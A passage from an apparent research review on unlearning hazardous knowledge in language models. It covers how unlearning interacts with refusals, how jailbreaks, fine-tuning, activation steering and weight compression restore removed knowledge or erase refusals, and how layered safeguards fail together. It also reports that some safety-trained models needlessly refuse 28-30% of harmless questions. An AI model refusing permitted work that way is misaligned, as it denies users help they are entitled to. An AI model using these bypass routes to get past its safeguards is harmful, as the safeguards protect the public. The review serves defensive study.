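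Some of what the models unlearned was wording rather than hazardous knowledge. The phrase "Here's a plan" became unlikely at the start of a harmful answer, while similar openings remained likely in harmless ones. The models also kept the ordinary facts behind the harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues asked them 100 harmless questions about related subjects, such as how cash machines and city water systems work. Llama-3.1 gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of the questions, and Mistral to 99%.

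That is good for users, but it suggests that the method mainly stops a model from using what it knows to give harmful answers. In this respect it is closer to refusal training than to removing virology knowledge, which targets the facts themselves.

The protection spread less well to requests whose harmful answers have little in common. Most pipe-bomb guides contain similar steps, but an article that plays down the Armenian genocide can use many different arguments. Biased answers to innocent-looking requests and answers whose harmfulness depends on context were also difficult to prevent.

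In a later version of the paper, retitled *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with up to 32 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-32B, prefilling succeeded 90% of the time before training, 91% after refusal training alone and 0% after Safe Unlearning.

### Protecting refusals and protecting knowledge

Vicuna and Mistral had weak safeguards to begin with. A developer who applies unlearning to a model that already refuses well also has to avoid damaging those refusals. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with Llama-2-7B-chat by adding a term to the training objective to preserve refusals, because earlier research had shown that fine-tuning could weaken them.

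Eraser uses gradient ascent to make harmful answers to 520 questions less likely, and stops once they are unlikely enough. It puts random text around each question to imitate a jailbreak. Two other loss terms keep the model's replies close to those of an untouched copy, one for refusals of the harmful questions and one for questions about things mentioned in the harmful answers. Without these protections, a model that had unlearned bomb-making gave only a vague answer about the uses of potassium nitrate, while the original model listed nine uses.

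Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 19.6% to 67.3% of the time on the training questions before Eraser, and 0.6% to 8.8% of the time afterwards. The refusal term contributed only a little to this drop. Without it, the AIM jailbreak succeeded 2.9% of the time instead of 0.6%. But Lu and colleagues counted only harmful replies, so we can't tell from their results whether the other replies were refusals or nonsense.

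The Eraser paper also showed that unlearning can appear to improve safety by damaging the model. Gradient ascent on random strings, with no harmful content, lowered the AIM jailbreak's success rate from 19.6% to 5.4%, but general ability fell too. When random strings were used with Eraser's other two loss terms, general ability recovered and AIM succeeded 19.0% of the time. The drop to 5.4% apparently happened because the model had become worse at following all instructions, including harmful ones.

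*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CKU, another method for limiting the damage from unlearning. CKU first estimates how much each neuron in selected layers matters for answering ordinary instructions by multiplying each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. CKU then freezes the top 80% of neurons in those layers and updates the rest by gradient ascent on harmful answers.

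| Method | How it protects general ability | How it protects refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Unlearning | Trains on helpful answers to harmless questions | Trains on new refusals |
| Eraser | Preserves answers about things named in the harmful text | Preserves the original model's refusals |
| CKU | Freezes neurons that matter for ordinary instructions | No specific protection |

CKU lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat from 11.5% to 4.2%, slightly below the rates with Eraser (4.6%) and Safe Unlearning (4.4%) in the same tests. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. A nonsensical reply would usually have counted as a success for the attack, so the model probably kept refusing even though no part of CKU's loss protected its refusals.

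It is unclear whether CKU's choice of which neurons to freeze matters much. When Shi and colleagues froze neurons at random, average accuracy on general tests was 57.4%, compared with 57.9% for the chosen neurons. They describe this as considerable degradation, but the gap is only about half a point. Freezing most of the neurons may matter more than freezing particular ones.

### How well the protection holds up

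One attack in Shi and colleagues' tests changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. Without the system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation), this attack succeeded 92% of the time against the original Llama-2 model, 79% after Eraser, 73% after Safe Unlearning and 71% after CKU. Keyword counting may inflate all of these rates, but these unlearning methods reduced the attack's success much less than they reduced GCG's.

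In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested the three methods on a new collection of 70,000 jailbreak prompts built from six kinds of attack. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the attacks' success rate was 21.2% without unlearning, 14.8% with Eraser, 13.5% with Safe Unlearning and 8.2% with CKU. The methods offered very little extra protection on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rates were 16.4%, 15.9%, 15.7% and 14.1%, in the same order. The harmful questions came from AdvBench, the collection that Eraser and CKU use for training, so unfamiliar topics can't explain the failures.

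Wang and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks activated parts of the middle layers that unlearning had barely changed. Their method repeatedly searches for jailbreaks that still work and trains the model to refuse them. It got down to 4.4% on the older model but only to 12.2% on the newer one.

Results also vary between models. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, fine-tuned four small models on medical instructions, with and without unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples. They tested the models with 20 kinds of jailbreak that the training hadn't included. The table gives the jailbreaks' success rates on harmful questions from GPTFuzzer.

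| Model | Original | Medical fine-tuning only | With plain unlearning | With Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 48.6% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 60.3% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2% | 39.2% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2% | 45.9% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

Eraser almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on one model but made hardly any difference on another. The results also support Lu and colleagues' reason for protecting refusals, since medical fine-tuning alone made three of the four models easier to jailbreak and made all four less safe on plain harmful questions.

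Sasaki and colleagues propose making a model forget everything except its specialty, so that developers don't have to predict which harmful answers to unlearn. The model then produces nonsense on other topics, which a separate rule replaces with a fixed refusal. In the medical experiments, jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The method could suit a medical assistant, but a general assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

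Some later results are more favourable. In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 79.6% of harmful prompts before unlearning, 86.9% after gradient ascent on harmful answers and 93.5% after CKU. Many of the prompts included jailbreaks. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, but a language model also rated the replies less harmful. They then tested whether these gains persist after further training.

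Needless refusals remain a problem. In *DualOptim+* (2026), which treats safety training as a form of unlearning, models trained with three different optimisation methods refused 28% to 30% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

### When a model unlearns refusals

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, studied the reverse case, in which the forget set consists of a model's own refusals on one topic. They wanted to know whether a developer could relax refusals in one area, as a medical chatbot might require, without affecting refusals in others. They targeted refusals on either cybersecurity or a broader category of harmful requests they call "safety", then measured refusals in seven areas.

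| Area tested | Mistral-7B: original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 93.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 18.3% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 71.0% |
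| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% |

Unlearning safety refusals affected nearly every area. It lowered cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting them directly did. "Safety" is a broad category that may overlap with the others, which could explain some of this. The fall in refusals of biased requests on Mistral, from 96.5% to 39.5%, is harder to explain by overlap.

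Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a narrower effect. On Mistral, refusals in the safety category fell by 30 percentage points. Mushtaq and colleagues report similar behaviour in Qwen, but its largest fall in refusals outside cybersecurity was about 10 points, below the 15-point threshold they use to highlight such changes. Two models and two topics aren't enough to predict how far the effect will spread with other models or topics.

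The problem barely showed in general knowledge scores. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 71.5% after it unlearned its safety refusals. Fine-tuning the models on compliant answers instead of unlearning refusals caused a similar spread, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread "emergent misalignment", a term from earlier work in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. But their own study measured only refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes a model that refuses less often after training from one that misbehaves across a wide range of prompts. It also describes the cause of such broad effects as an open question.

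### Overlapping concepts and a partial remedy

Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that refusals spread or disappear together when a model represents the topics similarly. For each of the two targeted topics, they found a direction in Mistral's activations at an early layer and measured how closely prompts from other areas matched it. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with all the other areas. These overlaps match the pattern of lost refusals and fit the evidence that different kinds of refusal share internal features. But this is a correlation based on two topics, and they didn't test whether reducing the overlap would limit the loss of refusals in other areas.

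To remedy this, they also trained the models on refusals from the other areas and on ordinary harmless instructions at the same time. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals then rose to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, even though the model had unlearned its safety refusals. Its refusals of biased requests rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Qwen's cybersecurity refusals rose from 13% to 55%, compared with 93% originally.

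Mushtaq and colleagues took the added refusals from areas they had already found to be affected. A developer may not know which areas those are, and the experiment doesn't show whether refusals would also recover in an area missing from the retain set.

This study bears only indirectly on removing dangerous knowledge, because the models unlearned a behaviour, refusing, rather than knowledge. They kept whatever they knew about cybersecurity and became more willing to share it. A developer removing that knowledge would normally have no reason to put refusals in the forget set.

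### What determines the direction

Unlearning's effect on refusal depends on what the forget set contains. A model that unlearns harmful answers, as in Safe Unlearning, learns to avoid helping with harm in general, while one that unlearns refusals, as in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments, learns to avoid refusing, including on other topics. Both studies use NPO, so the choice of loss can't explain these opposite effects.

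The same distinction may explain why gradient ascent strengthened refusals in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure* but weakened them in Sweeney's experiments. The first paper's forget set contained harmful answers, while Sweeney's contained secret codes, which are not examples of a model helping with anything harmful.

Refusal also depends on which replies a model learns in place of the forgotten ones. Lu and colleagues used an older method, GAM, to unlearn the same harmful answers as Eraser, but with random responses as replacements. GAM raised the AIM attack's success rate from 19.6% to 30.0%, whereas Eraser, which preserved refusals, lowered it to 0.6%. GAM did reduce the success of two other attacks.

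Training on refusals during unlearning isn't always necessary or sufficient to preserve them. CKU has no refusal term, but the models it started from already refused most harmful requests. In Sweeney's experiments, general refusals in the retain set didn't prevent the damage. Refusals closely related to the forgotten material may protect the model better than general ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the order of earlier training stages also strongly affects what unlearning does, including when the target is safety behaviour.

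A forget set of biology papers contains neither harmful answers to users nor refusals, so there is little reason to expect that unlearning it would make a model refuse more on other subjects. Jiang and colleagues' results with RMU fit this, since harmful replies became less common in biology but hardly changed overall. If a developer instead built the forget set from a chat model's own replies about pathogens, they would need to check it for refusals, because the model could unlearn those along with the biology.

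## Does further training bring unlearned knowledge back?

A developer can keep unlearning from damaging refusals by unlearning first and training the model to refuse afterwards. But that further training might bring back the unlearned knowledge. This is more likely if unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, which keeps it out of the model's answers but leaves it in the weights. Later training could then uncover it even if the training data contains none of it. If unlearning erased the knowledge from the weights, later training can restore it only by teaching it again.

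### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared how easily unlearning and refusal training can be reversed. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, one they treated with NPO, and one they trained with DPO to prefer refusals over correct answers on WMDP's hazardous subjects. They then fine-tuned each version on a handful of examples and retested it on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

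| Version | Biology score | After 10 harmless examples | After 5 hazardous examples | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% |

The harmless examples came from the retain set and contained none of the tested facts. Training on ten of them restored about nine-tenths of the accuracy that RMU had removed and two-thirds of what NPO had removed. Training on a thousand restored all the lost accuracy in every version.

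Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, but they describe the retain set as covering subjects such as general biology. Li and colleagues had already found that biology texts could restore what RMU removed, so they used Wikipedia articles instead. Adding refusal training later could therefore also undo the unlearning. To stop a model from refusing every biology question, developers train it on helpful answers to harmless ones, and those answers resemble the text that reversed the unlearning.

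Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without any training. They raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, level with the original model's, by changing only its activations as it ran. Changing activations can't have taught the model any biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The same approach raised the NPO version's score to 45.1% and the refusal-trained version's to 50.7%.

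A near-chance score on WMDP is poor evidence that knowledge has been erased. Refusal training on these subjects lowered the score as far as unlearning did, even though the test gives a model no way to decline.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and a multiple-choice test, which may overstate how much useful help an attacker would get. Some attack prompts got the RMU model to discuss WMDP questions fluently again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

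### Facts that nobody could guess

Recovery after training on hazardous text is harder to interpret, because the model might be learning the subject again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate remembering from relearning. They define removal like this:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights after training, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, nobody could work out from the unlearned weights which year the training data gave.

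Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They divided the facts into five groups, had the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). Since the four groups don't reveal the answers to the fifth, correct answers on the fifth must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

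Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This measure gives some credit for guessing. If the original scored 65% and the unlearned model 57.2%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained about 80% of the original's advantage over chance, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of what it had hidden.

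Facts learned in fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. Tests that use newly taught facts, such as TOFU's invented authors and Sweeney's secret codes, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for dangerous biology, which a model picks up in pretraining.

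Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts can show that the others survived, but it can't prove that they are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some might not uncover the rest.

Both studies date from 2024 and cover the methods of that time. Researchers have since tried to explain why suppressed knowledge returns, and some newer methods hold up much better under retraining. Testing has been slower to change. As late as August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya objected in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* that existing benchmarks don't include active attempts to extract unlearned information. Their extended version of WMDP includes such attempts, as well as harmless questions close to the removed subject.

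### Weights that hold knowledge down

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the memory intact and adds something that counteracts it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Erase or Hide?* by measuring how much each neuron contributes to a forgotten answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. The result is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

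Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −1 to an answer, for a total of 4. Unlearning could bring the total to 0 by shrinking the first two contributions to 0.5 each, which would be erasure. It could also leave those two unchanged and move the third from −1 to −5. The model gives the same output either way, but the second result is fragile. If later training weakens the −5 to −2, the total rises to 3 and most of the knowledge returns, even though it never appeared in the training data.

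In most of the models they examined, Yang and colleagues found the second pattern, in which negative contributions had grown by more than positive ones had shrunk. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 1,000 general instructions from Alpaca. In models unlearned with existing methods, accuracy on the forgotten facts, which concerned celebrities, rose from 0% to between 14% and 33% on Llama-3.2-3B and to between 18% and 64% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Some of this rise may be chance. The score seems to cover only questions that the models got wrong after unlearning, so any training that changed their answers would make a few of them right.

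*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* applies the same idea to hazardous knowledge. Its method, FDCU, calculates a similar product for each weight. It then sharply limits changes to any weight that doesn't already promote the harmful output, so that unlearning can't turn that weight into an inhibitor. A second limit protects weights that matter for general text.

The researchers unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then retrained each model on a random fifth of the forget set. These are the WMDP scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

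| Method | Biology, before → after retraining | Cybersecurity, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% → 52.4% | 35.4% → 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% → 41.2% | 27.2% → 38.5% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% → 35.2% | 33.2% → 35.6% |
| CIR | 32.4% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 27.1% |
| FDCU | 31.9% → 32.5% | 27.3% → 27.4% |

ELM trains a model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject. SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, penalises the growth of negative contributions. Gradient ascent was the least resistant to retraining, but its cybersecurity score afterwards is suspiciously high, because none of the three models in Li and colleagues' RMU tests scored above 52% on cybersecurity even before unlearning, and two were much larger than the model retrained here. Retraining on hazardous text may have taught the model something new as well as uncovering old knowledge.

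In a separate experiment, the researchers unlearned harmful answers and measured refusals of harmful prompts before and after retraining. They call this retraining benign but also say its data was part of the forget set, which held descriptions of things named in harmful requests.

| Method | Llama-3-8B refusals, before → after retraining | Qwen2.5-3B refusals, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
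| No unlearning | 79.6% → 70.7% | 62.9% → 54.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% → 78.6% | 79.6% → 57.7% |
| CKU | 93.5% → 80.3% | 87.7% → 81.1% |
| CIR | 93.0% → 91.5% | 90.5% → 89.5% |
| FDCU | 93.9% → 91.7% | 91.0% → 88.6% |

Gradient ascent made both Llama and Qwen refuse more often than the untreated models. Llama kept this gain after further training, because the unlearned and untreated models lost about the same number of points, but Qwen lost nearly all of it. The extra refusals from unlearning can therefore be as temporary as the forgetting.

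The evidence that inhibiting weights cause this is mixed. Without the limit on new inhibitors, Qwen's refusals fell 9.3 points after retraining, from 90.5% to 81.2%, compared with 2.4 points under the full method. With a random limit in place of both limits, refusals started lower but fell only 2.5 points, from 82.1% to 79.6%. Restricting which weights can change may therefore help whether or not those weights would have become inhibitors.

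CIR was about as durable as FDCU, but its developers explain the return of unlearned knowledge differently. They argue that ordinary unlearning damages general features shared by harmful and harmless text, so later training on almost anything would repair those features and bring the harmful ability back. CIR avoids this by leaving the shared features out of its updates. In the WMDP experiments, FDCU used CIR's loss, and FDCU's limits added little to what CIR achieved alone. Both explanations imply that harmless training can undo unlearning, so observing this doesn't show which is right.

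### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without any training. Developers often compress a finished model to save memory, and 4-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between levels, the weight will usually round to the same value as before, and the change is lost.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimates the smallest gap in Llama-3.1-8B at about 0.00084. Gradient ascent spreads its effect over billions of weights and typically changes each by around 0.000001. The paper reports WMDP scores before and after compression for six existing methods and its own, MANSU, and the table gives some of these results. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use a reference model.

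| Method | Model and subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| NPO | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| MANSU | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| NPO | Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 36.0% | 39.3% |
| SimNPO | Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 27.0% | 40.3% |

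Compression restored half of what SimNPO had removed from Qwen, but only a tenth of what gradient ascent had removed from Llama. The Llama result is hard to interpret because gradient ascent had cut the model's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%, no better than guessing. On biology questions, three of the six Llama models unlearned with existing methods regained some accuracy, two stayed the same and one lost a little more. In 2025, an earlier study reported recovery of up to 83%.

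If rounding cancelled every change that unlearning made to the weights, all the knowledge would return. Some changes probably survive because some weights are close to the boundary between two rounding levels. When a change is a hundredth of the gap between levels, about one weight in a hundred is close enough to the boundary to cross it, and rounding then moves that weight by the whole gap. This preserves much of the average change but adds noise.

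MANSU concentrates its changes on about 3% of the weights and enlarges any that rounding would erase. Compression then lowered its scores slightly, although its 39% on biology was still well above chance. Sadhu and colleagues also repeated their search for the parts of the model that produce the forgotten answers. A score of 0 means those parts are unchanged, and 1 means they have stopped working as before. MANSU scored 1.14 on Llama's biology knowledge. LUNAR, which redirects activations, scored 0.04, so it had suppressed the answers but left the parts that produce them almost unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues didn't retrain the models, so it isn't clear whether a high score predicts that knowledge will stay gone.

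Refusal training may have the same problem, since it too can make small changes to many weights, but Sadhu and colleagues didn't measure refusals. A developer who plans to release a compressed model should test both knowledge and refusals on the compressed version.

### More refusals, almost the same knowledge

Unlearning can also make a model refuse more while removing hardly any knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) used gradient ascent on passages about cyberattacks and restricted the updates to protect answers to harmless questions in the same fields. In the single-layer example from earlier, an unlearning step adds (b·x)a to the layer's output for an input x. Ronchetti's method finds the main directions in the activations for harmless questions and removes them from b. For a harmless input that lies along those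 directions, b·x is then zero and the output doesn't change.

Ronchetti tested the method on four small open models, using pairs of hazardous and harmless requests that the training hadn't included.

| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
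| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen complied with far fewer hazardous requests, but its WMDP score fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. All four models still answered nearly every harmless request. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost a lot of general knowledge.

The training data contained no refusals, so the extra ones must have come from earlier training. Ronchetti suggests that when hazardous text becomes less likely, a model that already tends to refuse will refuse instead. SmolLM3 almost never refused to begin with, so this would not apply to it. This agrees with CKU's results, where models that already refused kept doing so without a refusal term in the loss. In Sweeney's experiments, by contrast, gradient ascent badly weakened refusals. The difference may be that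 Ronchetti capped the loss and changed only the last quarter of the layers.

This method left the knowledge in Qwen, although a developer who looked only at refusals would think it had worked very well. In a second test, putting one harmless question and answer before hazardous requests raised Qwen's compliance after unlearning from 1.5% to 15.8%.

Ronchetti also fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen model on hazardous text for 100 steps and saw no recovery on WMDP. But unlearning had lowered the score by only about one percentage point, so there was little to recover, as Ronchetti acknowledges.

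### Which should come first?

Most of the evidence concerns models that had refusal training before unlearning, including Ronchetti's models, Sweeney's models and the Llama models treated with TAR. With this order, no later refusal training can disturb the unlearning, but the unlearning can damage the refusals, as happened with TAR and in Sweeney's experiments with gradient ascent.

Refusal training before unlearning probably doesn't make the dangerous knowledge harder to find. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues showing that training after pretraining largely leaves knowledge where it was stored. An unlearning method that targets particular parts of the model could therefore target much the same parts before or after refusal training.

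The timing of refusal training affects how easily unlearning can remove the refusals. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, researchers trained four copies of each model on the same four datasets but put the safety data first, second, third or last. They then applied unlearning to the refusals that the safety data had taught. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the safety data came first and by 2.9 when it came last.

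The paper also proves, for a simple linear model, that unlearning magnifies differences left by the order of training. If $\Delta\theta_0$ is the difference between the weights of two models before unlearning, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

Each unlearning step multiplies the difference between two models by I + M, where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. Along a direction where M equals 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so a difference of 0.1 grows to about 11.7 after 50 steps. Two models that behave almost identically before unlearning can therefore behave very differently after it. This means a developer can't assume that a method tested on one training sequence will be safe on another.

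These experiments are weak evidence that a developer who trains refusals before unlearning should do the unlearning soon afterwards. But the experiments removed refusals on purpose, and unlearning virology might affect recently trained refusals differently.

Models are also often trained to unlearn and to refuse at the same time, though the forget set is usually harmful answers. Safe Unlearning and Eraser include refusals in the loss, and circuit breaking can include them in its retain set. In *DualOptim+*, the forget set is 2,000 safety instructions and the retain set is 20,000 instructions from Alpaca, but the model learns from both by ordinary fine-tuning. This is refusal training, so we can learn little from it about removing knowledge. Gu and colleagues' ReVa is more relevant because it builds refusal into the unlearning of hazardous biology.

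A developer who wants refusals to be the last thing a model learns could unlearn first, but the unlearning would have to withstand later training. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a penalty meant to preserve unlearning through any later training. The researchers trained for this with a single unrelated dataset, then tested the models on six fine-tuning tasks. On WMDP, the unlearning was 23% more robust on average than RMU's.

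Some methods achieve this durability but greatly reduce the model's general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compares several unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned to bring WMDP scores close to chance. Three scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on MMLU, while one designed to resist relearning scored 41.4%. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 58.1% in Li and colleagues' tests.

There appears to be no published test of whether ordinary refusal training brings back hazardous knowledge that a model has unlearned. Gu and colleagues' "I don't know" training on an RMU model comes closest, but it taught the model to admit ignorance rather than to recognise harmful requests. Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment used filtered models, which had no suppressed knowledge to uncover.

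During refusal training, helpful answers to harmless biology questions might weaken the suppression of unlearned knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues' ten examples did, while refusals of hazardous questions might strengthen it. Both could happen at once, so the model could regain hazardous knowledge but refuse to answer questions about it. A WMDP score alone wouldn't reveal this, because refusal training can lower the score without removing any knowledge.

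A useful experiment would start with four copies of one unlearned model. Researchers would give the first copy no further training, and train the second only on helpful answers, the third only on refusals, and the fourth on a normal mixture of both. They would then briefly fine-tune every copy on the same harmless text to weaken any refusals, and compare WMDP scores before and after. If the copies with refusal training ended up with higher scores than the copies without it, the refusal training had probably made the unlearned knowledge easier to recover.

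## Do knowledge removal and other safeguards add up?

Whichever safeguard a developer adds first, the reason for using both is that one may stop what the other misses. The chance that an attack beats both is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

Here A means that the attack gets past refusal, B means that it gets a useful answer despite the knowledge removal, and P(B | A) is the chance of B among attacks that get past refusal. If each safeguard alone misses one attack in ten, as in the earlier example, P(B | A) is 10% when the safeguards fail independently and 100% when they miss the same attacks.

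*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for layers as a product of their failure rates, which holds only if the layers fail independently. For two layers that don't, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint failure rate as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. With both rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers but still better than either layer alone.

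Long before language models, engineers knew that layers of protection don't always fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson measured this in software that runs several versions of the same program. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that it also holds for safeguards around a language model. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Estimates based on separate tests of each layer also overstated how well the whole stack worked, wherever there was enough data to distinguish the estimate from the actual result.

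None of their seven safeguards removed knowledge. Under jailbreaks, failures of knowledge removal and refusal may be less correlated than failures of those seven safeguards were, but fine-tuning may undo both at once. P(B | A) therefore depends on the type of attack, and a single figure for a pair of safeguards can be misleading.

### How much refusal is missing knowledge worth?

An answer can be partly useful, so pass or fail is too crude for weighing the two safeguards against each other. A simple measure of risk is

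$$\text{risk}=(1-r)\times u$$

where r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and u is the average usefulness of its answers to the rest, from 0 to 1. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Model | Refuses (r) | Usefulness of other answers (u) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge removed, refusal weaker | 80% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Knowledge removed, refusal weaker still | 70% | 0.2 | 0.06 |
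| Knowledge removed, 80% refusal, facts in the prompt | 80% | 1 | 0.20 |

The second model answers four times as many harmful requests as the first, but it is slightly safer because its answers are only a fifth as useful. If it refused fewer than 75% of harmful requests, removing the knowledge would have done more harm than good.

The last row assumes that users paste the missing facts into their prompts and that this makes the answers fully useful again. The risk is then four times that of the original model. If only a share s of harmful requests include the facts, the second model's risk is 0.04 + 0.16s, which exceeds the original model's 0.05 once s is above about 6%.

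Knowledge removal can make up for weaker refusals only in the subject the developer removed. One of the Llama models treated with TAR complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, up from 4.3%. If compliance rose by the same factor for dangerous biology, the risk there would still fall as long as the model's answers were less than 23% as useful as before. But HEx-PHI covers many other kinds of harm, and removing virology doesn't make advice on fraud less useful. TAR did damage the model's general abilities, which may have made all its answers worse, but developers wouldn't want to rely on that.

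A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which would lower u even without knowledge removal. This effect is shrinking as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. The jailbreaks harmed reasoning considerably more than recall of facts, which is what knowledge removal targets. For a strong model with full knowledge, u is probably close to 1 once refusal has failed.

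In practice, u is hard to measure. It has to be measured on answers to requests that got past refusal, which may differ from typical requests. A WMDP score is a poor substitute, because a model could fail a virology quiz and still give useful help with equipment or planning.

### Filtering and circuit breaking in the same model

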